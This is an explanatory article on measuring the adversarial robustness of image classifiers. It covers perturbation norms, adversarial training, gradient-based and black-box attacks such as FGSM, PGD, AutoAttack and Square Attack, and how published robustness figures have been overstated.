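# Testing Whether Adversarially Trained Models Withstand Small Perturbations: Attack Strength, Detection Rates and Evaluation Errors

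## What a robustness claim says and what a test of it measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The most studied defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs during training and fit the model to them. They then publish a figure for how well the finished model withstands these alterations. For example, one image classifier still labels 73.71% of its test images correctly when an attacker may shift every color value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255. This figure is much harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, which requires testing each image only once. Robustness concerns every permitted alteration of each image, and nobody can try them all, so the published figure depends on how hard and how well somebody searched for alterations that fool the model.

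### Measuring a small change

In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They chose whether to raise or lower each value using the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error grows as each input value rises. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images. A human viewer sees no difference between the two pictures.

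A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows how small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose an attacker moves every one of n values by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This effect grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, three per pixel, so with ε at 8/255 the sum moves by about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the sum by less than 2m if the weights are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for attackers to exploit them in the same way.

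To say how small a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one length. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general form for a perturbation v:

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ0 "norm" simply counts how many places have changed. Here are two changes to a 32×32 color image, one spread thinly over the whole picture and one confined to a single pixel, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

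| Norm | Every value moved by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ0 | 1,024 pixels (3,072 values) | 1 pixel (3 values) |

By ℓ2 length the two are practically equal. By ℓ∞ the single white pixel is about thirty times larger, and by ℓ1 it is about thirty times smaller. A claim of robustness in one norm therefore cannot stand in for a claim in another. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Neither limit contains the other. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 may fall entirely on one value and change it by 0.5. (Notation adds some confusion of its own. Authors who put pixel values on a scale from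 0 to 255 write ε = 8 for what others write as 8/255, and some ℓ0 counts refer to pixels, others to color values.)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest alteration the attacker may make. It is supposed to be small enough that the correct label stays correct, and at 8/255 this holds for most images but not all. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.71% model and then examined the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled them. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one confident human, gave the original label, and 727 images failed that test. Some had become ambiguous, and others plainly showed an object of a different class. The panel was small and its three human raters came from the team itself, but the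 result suggests that a perfect score at this ε may not be a sensible target.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

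Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, f the model with parameters θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for a given image and model. The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that make this highest loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. In practice developers alternate between the two. For each batch of training images, they run a short attack on each image against the current model, then update the parameters on the altered images.

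Training only approximates the inner maximum, because a short attack finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. With the exact maximum, a sufficiently small loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the model on the training data. In an early version of the method, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean images and images altered in a single gradient step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model's error rate on single-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on single-step examples with a large ε had no robustness to attacks that take several steps, because the networks had fitted the narrow set of examples that the single-step attack produces.

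### What a complete claim includes

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they may do and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or easily refuted by making a change too large for any model to cope with. The norm and ε determine what the attacker may do. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

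The result of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model and its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the winning label. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists a gray-box category. An attacker without access to the model can build adversarial examples on their own model and hope that they transfer. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack in three ways against a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The attack cut accuracy to 50.0% using the model's own gradients, to 64.2% using gradients from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% using gradients from a copy that had no adversarial training. An evaluator who ran only the last of these would have reported that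 the model was nearly invulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, following the principle from cryptography that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

A complete claim includes the dataset, the norm, ε, the attacker's knowledge, the attack effort (how many steps, restarts or queries the evaluator used) and what counts as a success. The claim for the 73.71% model covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255 and an attacker who has full access to the model. The attack effort is set by the fixed settings of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and any wrong label counts as a success. Unlike the other items, attack effort describes the test and is rarely a fair limit to place on the adversary. Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient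 steps but not 1,000. Queries are a partial exception, because a model's owner can restrict them.

The dataset entry should also give the number of images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness on 1,024 validation images. For a model with robust accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,024 images and 0.5 with the full 10,000. Neighboring models on a leaderboard often differ by less than 1.4 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the test images and three attacks, and its accuracy figures are about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard.

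### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Developers usually report clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, which is the share it still labels correctly under every attack tried within ε. Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy because adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found that their clean accuracy averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

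Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack causes an error, and its value depends on whether inputs the model already got wrong are counted. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so out of 10,000 images, it labels 9,368 correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it. Its error rate under attack is 2,629 in 10,000, or 26.3%, but 632 of those images were wrong before the attack. The attack caused the other 1,997 errors, which is 21.3% of the 9,368 images the model first got right. Both figures are correct, and either could be published as "the attack success rate". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples only for images that the model first gets right, which leads to the smaller number. Carlini and colleagues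 note that papers differ on this requirement.

The choice can even reverse a ranking. Of two adjacent models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, the first has 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy, and the second has 88.74% and 66.10%. The first is slightly better by robust accuracy. But attacks succeed on 27.8% of the images that the first model classified correctly before the attack, compared with 25.5% for the second, so the second looks better by this measure. It benefits from having misclassified more of the difficult images before the attack, because those images are not counted. Robust accuracy over all test images is safer for comparing models, since a model cannot improve it by misclassifying images before the attack.

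### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation within ε. An attack tries only some of these perturbations. If no perturbation within ε fools the model on a given image, the test correctly counts that image as robust. If one does but the attack misses it, the test still counts the image as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than true robust accuracy.

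It is impossible to test every allowed perturbation of an image. With ε at 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, which gives up to roughly 10^3780 possible images. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robustness exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known and probably none exists.

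How far the bound lies above the model's true robust accuracy depends on the attack. Against the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, a single-step attack left 56.1% accuracy, seven steps left 50.0%, and twenty steps left 45.8%. RobustBench now lists the model from that work at 44.04%. A twelve-point drop like this requires no change in the model's robustness. That model was carefully tested, and estimates for other defenses have been further off. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded on every image. When Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of attacks on more than 50 published models, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. Anyone can confirm a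 successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model and checking the output, but a failed attack doesn't show that every other attack on that image would fail.

Certification proves mathematically that no perturbation within ε changes the model's answer on a given image. The share of images with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For one CIFAR-10 model trained to be certifiable, RobustBench lists 32.64% under attack and 32.24% proven, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points, or 40 images. Few adversarially trained models have bounds this tight, but achieving them lowered this model's clean accuracy to only 44.73%. For models not trained for certification, the proven bound is often far below the actual robustness. Carlini and colleagues also stress that the proofs cover only the images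 examined and guarantee nothing about new ones.

### Detectors and their two error rates

Some systems add a detector, a component that tries to recognize adversarial examples and reject them before or alongside classification. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects, and its false-negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs it lets through. Many detectors compute a suspicion score and reject any input whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also rejects more clean ones. Either rate means little alone, because a detector that rejects everything has a false-negative rate of zero. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the trade-off over a range of thresholds.

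When attacks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and rejects 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

Evaluators can estimate the false-positive rate from a sample of ordinary clean inputs. The false-negative rate depends on which attack produced the adversarial inputs. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for perturbations that fool the classifier and keep the suspicion score low, so the false-negative rate measured on one attack's output may be far lower than the rate such an attacker would achieve. Robust accuracy measured with one attack may be too high for the same reason.

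## Attacking within a fixed perturbation budget

A robustness test usually starts with fixed-budget attacks, which search for any perturbation of size at most ε that causes an error. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that causes one. Each fixed-budget attack attempts the inner maximization in adversarial training. The simplest computes one gradient per image, while AutoAttack may evaluate the model thousands of times per image.

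### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The attack that turned the panda into a gibbon is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss as a linear function of the input near x:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each input value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. It can ignore the sizes of the entries because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value less would not allow another to move further. The attacker must also clip the result by setting any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range. For an 8-bit image, the range is 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

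On a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε at 0.25. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the best direction at x may be poor farther out, and FGSM cannot adjust because it takes a single step. For this reason, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues was about ten points higher under FGSM than under an attack with twenty smaller steps.

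### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller version of the same step and computes a new gradient each time. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection pulls each value back to within ε of its original. Under an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε, and the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name. It "descends" on the negative of the loss.)

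Suppose a classifier has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.75 and answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. The input (0.50, 0.95) belongs to class A and scores 0.35, so the classifier gets it right. Let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.07. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂, so the gradient of the loss has the signs (−, +). Before clipping, the permitted region runs from 0.40 to 0.60 for x₁ and from 0.85 to 1.05 for x₂.

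| | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.35 | A |
| Step 1: move by 0.07 | 0.43 | 1.02 | | |
| Project to within 0.10 of the start | 0.43 | 1.02 | | |
| Clip to the range 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.04 | A |
| Step 2: move by 0.07 | 0.36 | 1.07 | | |
| Project to within 0.10 of the start | 0.40 | 1.05 | | |
| Clip to the range 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.05 | B |

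The classifier is still right after one step, though barely, and wrong after two. FGSM would have reached (0.40, 1.00) in one step, because the signs of a linear model's gradient are the same everywhere. On a neural network, the second step would use the gradient at (0.43, 1.00), whose signs might differ from the first gradient's.

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a better gradient attack would not have raised the loss much further. However, their evidence covers only their own networks and one loss function, and PGD is far less effective against some other models.

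### Step size, steps and restarts

The evaluator has to choose α and the number of steps together. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, the attack cannot reach the edge of the permitted region. If α is very large, the attack jumps from one side of the region to the other and never settles on a maximum of the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε at 8/255. The Torchattacks library uses ten such steps by default. Croce and Hein tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of models and found that ε/4 was most often the best, though not for every model.

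A restart runs the attack again from another random point within ε, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. Mądry and colleagues tested restarts and longer runs on their MNIST model, with ε at 0.3. A single run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, and a single run of 100 steps left 91.8%. Twenty runs of 40 steps left 90.4%, using eight times as many steps as the single 100-step run, and twenty runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. The number of steps needed depends on the model, and an evaluator can find it only by adding steps until the result stops changing.

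### The loss function

An attack can fail with any number of steps if its loss function gives it no usable direction. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest. Write z_i for the logit of class i and z_y for the logit of the correct class. Most developers train with the cross-entropy loss, and PGD attacks usually maximize it too:

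$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 5, 3 and 1 to three classes, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer on any image, so it is exactly as robust as before. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack stays at its starting point.

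Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and an attack using cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. With a different loss function, they reduced the model's accuracy to 41.16%.

One alternative, from Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This margin is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the example it is −2, or −200 after the multiplication, so its gradient does not vanish when the model is confident. It still depends on the scale of the logits, though, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here too. They therefore divide the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit, and call the result the difference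 of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, so the loss requires at least three classes. In the example the loss equals −2/4, or −0.5, and scaling the logits doesn't change it. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using the same attack algorithm each time. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR were close on average, but the margin loss had worse failures. On one model it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never left accuracy more than five points lower.

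### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Targeted attacks can be useful even when an evaluator counts any wrong label as a success. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may miss another class that is within reach. A targeted attack pushes toward one chosen class, and the evaluator repeats it for several classes and counts a success if any run causes an error. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), Croce and Hein compared an untargeted DLR attack with a version that targeted each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The targeted version left lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models, in one case 35.93% instead of 48.41%. It used nine runs against the untargeted version's five, but the number of runs does not alone determine which attack is stronger, since on MNIST the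 untargeted version did better on most models despite having fewer runs.

### APGD: a step size that adjusts itself

With so many settings to choose, an evaluator can easily, even unintentionally, pick a combination that makes a model look good. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the evaluator has no settings to choose. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD that adjusts the step size during the run.

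APGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. With 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

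After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. It keeps the initial step size past iteration 22 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. The long early steps explore the region, and the shorter later steps maximize the loss near the best point found. With ε at 8/255, halving the step size at all eight checkpoints shrinks it from 16/255 to a sixteenth of 1/255. Each update also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the long early steps from changing direction abruptly.

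Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, using the same number of iterations for each attack. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with DLR loss. Where APGD did worse, it was mostly on models where PGD worked best with a constant step size of 2ε. The gradient is probably not very informative on such models, and PGD with huge steps amounts to a partly informed random search.

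Other software may use different settings for APGD. Torchattacks, for instance, runs it for ten iterations by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack. A paper that reports accuracy "under APGD" should therefore also state the number of iterations.

### FAB: heading for the decision boundary

AutoAttack's third attack is the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, a minimum-norm attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). To use it within a fixed budget, AutoAttack counts a success whenever the perturbation FAB finds is no larger than ε.

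FAB looks for the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. Near the current point it replaces the boundary between the correct class c and another class l with a flat approximation, at a distance of

$$d_p = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

For ℓ∞, q is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the two-input example, the distance is 0.35/(3 + 2) = 0.07. But moving both inputs by 0.07 gives (0.43, 1.02), which is outside the valid range. Clipping changes this to (0.43, 1.00), where the classifier still outputs "A". DeepFool, an older attack, fails in this way. FAB accounts for the valid range from the start. Because x₂ can rise by only 0.05, FAB lowers x₁ by 0.083 and lands exactly on the decision boundary.

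A neural network's boundary is curved, so FAB has to repeat the process. In each iteration it projects both the current point and the original image onto the flat approximation and takes a weighted average of the two results, which keeps the search near the original. It steps slightly past the boundary to make sure it crosses. Once the model gives a wrong answer, FAB records the perturbation, moves a tenth of the way back toward the original image and searches for a smaller one. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the rescaling that makes cross-entropy attacks fail has no effect on FAB.

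The original version computes a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers nine wrong classes, one at a time.

### Square Attack: no gradients at all

A model may have adversarial examples within ε even when following its gradients does not find them. AutoAttack therefore ends with a black-box attack, which uses only the model's scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced this attack, which is based on random search. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color value by ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, within each color channel, shifts the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the change only if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring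 other class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, with sides shrinking from 29 pixels to 4 over 5,000 queries on a 32×32 image under AutoAttack's settings.

The square shape suits many image classifiers, whose first layer applies small square filters across the picture. A square of altered pixels completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with squares, compared with 401 when they scattered the same number of altered pixels and chose the sign of each change independently.

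Random search sometimes lowers a model's accuracy much more than a gradient-based attack does. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness and attacked it under an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. PGD, which uses gradients, left 59.8% accuracy after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, left 16.7%.

### How images pass through AutoAttack

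AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order, and each works only on the images that survived the ones before it:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with a targeted form of DLR, 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, one run of up to 5,000 queries.

An image that fails early costs little, while one that survives everything has gone through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries.

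Croce and Hein also ran each attack alone on every image, and the results show why they used more than one. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five CIFAR-10 models, where ε is 8/255 for the first four and nearly the same, 0.031, for the last. The first is the standard adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The second uses bilateral adversarial training, a later variant. The third uses Jacobian regularization, which trains a model so that its gradients with respect to the input look like natural images. The fourth replaces the cross-entropy loss in training. The last, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump as the input changes.

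| Defense | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
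| Different training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the standard model, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 4,475 of the 10,000 images correctly classified, and the other three attacks together cause only 71 more errors. On the bilateral model, they cause 4,269 more. FAB fails completely against k-winners-take-all, where Square is the strongest attack, but Square is the weakest against Jacobian regularization. Targeted DLR is the most dependable. On every model that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under targeted DLR was within 12 points of accuracy under the best single attack, whereas the gap for APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points. Combining the attacks can lower accuracy further than any single attack does, because different attacks succeed on different images. For the bilateral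 model, the combined accuracy is about two points below that under the best single attack.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. They used the original models where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the developers' code. For 48 of the 49, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its results show only one.) The median drop was about 3.9 percentage points, but eight models lost more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which might explain small differences but hardly drops this large.

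The one exception was a model whose developers had reported 52.81%, slightly lower than the 52.84% AutoAttack gave. The developers had used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. That is 36,000 iterations per image, roughly nineteen times as many gradient-based iterations as AutoAttack uses. A thorough evaluator could evidently get a reliable number before AutoAttack existed, but few evaluators got one.

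These errors also distorted the ranking of defenses. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported robust accuracy dropped from 68.7% to 36.45%. The reported figures had put it more than 20 points ahead of the standard model of Mądry and colleagues, whose method it was supposed to improve on, but it fell below that model's 44.04%.

Croce and Hein also tested defenses that add randomness to the model, so the same image may get different answers on different runs. For these defenses, they changed APGD to average 20 gradients at each step and Square to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations. They left FAB out of the combined test because the images it produces are so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again. In nine tests, robust accuracy was 5.9 to 37.7 points lower than reported.

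### Which models AutoAttack suits

AutoAttack's standard settings assume a deterministic model with usable gradients. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, has turned these assumptions into admission rules. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- **The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.** Some defenses round each input value to one of a few levels, so that a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Only gradient-free attacks or specially adapted ones then work, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker.
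- **The model gives the same output every time for the same input.** Randomness makes the gradients noisy. It also makes robust accuracy itself harder to define, since an image may be classified correctly on one run and not on the next.
- **The model does not run an optimization loop to produce its answer.** Some defenses solve a small optimization problem for each input before classifying it. Computing gradients through all of those steps is very difficult or extremely expensive.

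The rules exclude some defenses that may be sound, such as those that use randomness, which is the basis of one method of certification. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they know of no standard test that works reliably on the excluded types, and they expect to relax the rules if someone develops one. Submitters must also have a public paper and share the model's parameters so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its parameters, but they mark the result as unverified.

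People can still run AutoAttack on models that break these three conditions, but automatic checks that Croce and Hein added in September 2021 warn the user if a model appears to do so. Randomized models are easy to evaluate incorrectly because the standard version decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation. Suppose an altered image fools a randomized model in three runs out of ten. If AutoAttack checks it on one of those three, it stores the image as a success and stops looking for a stronger one, but the model will usually classify that image correctly on later runs. Buntender, in *AutoAttackFix*, changed this selection rule for a study of defenses that use a randomized image generator to clean up each input.

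A model that meets all three conditions can still trigger another warning if Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient-based attacks had left. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only its scores, so such a gap suggests that the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues based this rule on their experience with k-winners-take-all, where Square lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Running it 30 times instead of once lowered accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. After a warning, the evaluator should try stronger attacks before publishing the robust accuracy. The warning does not prove that the model is weak, since on MNIST Square was the best or equal best of the four attacks for all nine models, including well-tested ones.

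## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

For each image, a minimum-norm attack such as FAB returns the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. An evaluator can use these sizes to calculate robust accuracy at any ε from a single run over the test set, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε. Some older minimum-norm attacks are simpler than FAB, and some newer ones are faster.

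### DeepFool: repeated linearization

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact solution. Suppose a two-class model computes a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and answers according to its sign. The decision boundary is then flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

with an ℓ2 length of |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. On a neural network, DeepFool uses the same kind of flat approximation as FAB. It jumps to where the approximation puts the boundary, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the answer changes.

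Take a model with two inputs and the score x₁² + x₂² − 0.25. It answers "A" outside a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin and "B" inside it. The input (0.6, 0.8) lies at distance 1 from the origin, so the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has length 0.5. DeepFool approaches the circle like this:

| | Distance from the origin | Score | Estimated distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
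| Start | 1.0000 | 0.7500 | 0.3750 |
| After step 1 | 0.6250 | 0.1406 | 0.1125 |
| After step 2 | 0.5125 | 0.0127 | 0.0123 |
| After step 3 | 0.5002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The first estimate is a quarter too short because the score flattens toward the center. Later estimates are better, but the search approaches the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. Here that gives a length of 0.51, enough to land inside the circle.

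With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class and moves toward the nearest. This greedy method may miss the smallest perturbation, as its developers acknowledge. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, which may not lie on the shortest route from the original image. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's own ℓ2 length, compared with 12% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, since FGSM had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. An older optimization method averaged 2.4% but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

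### Carlini and Wagner: weighing size against success

Carlini and Wagner put the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack into a single quantity to minimize. For a chosen target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

The function f measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest other logit, and is zero once the target's logit is at least as high. The constant c weights this shortfall against the size of the perturbation.

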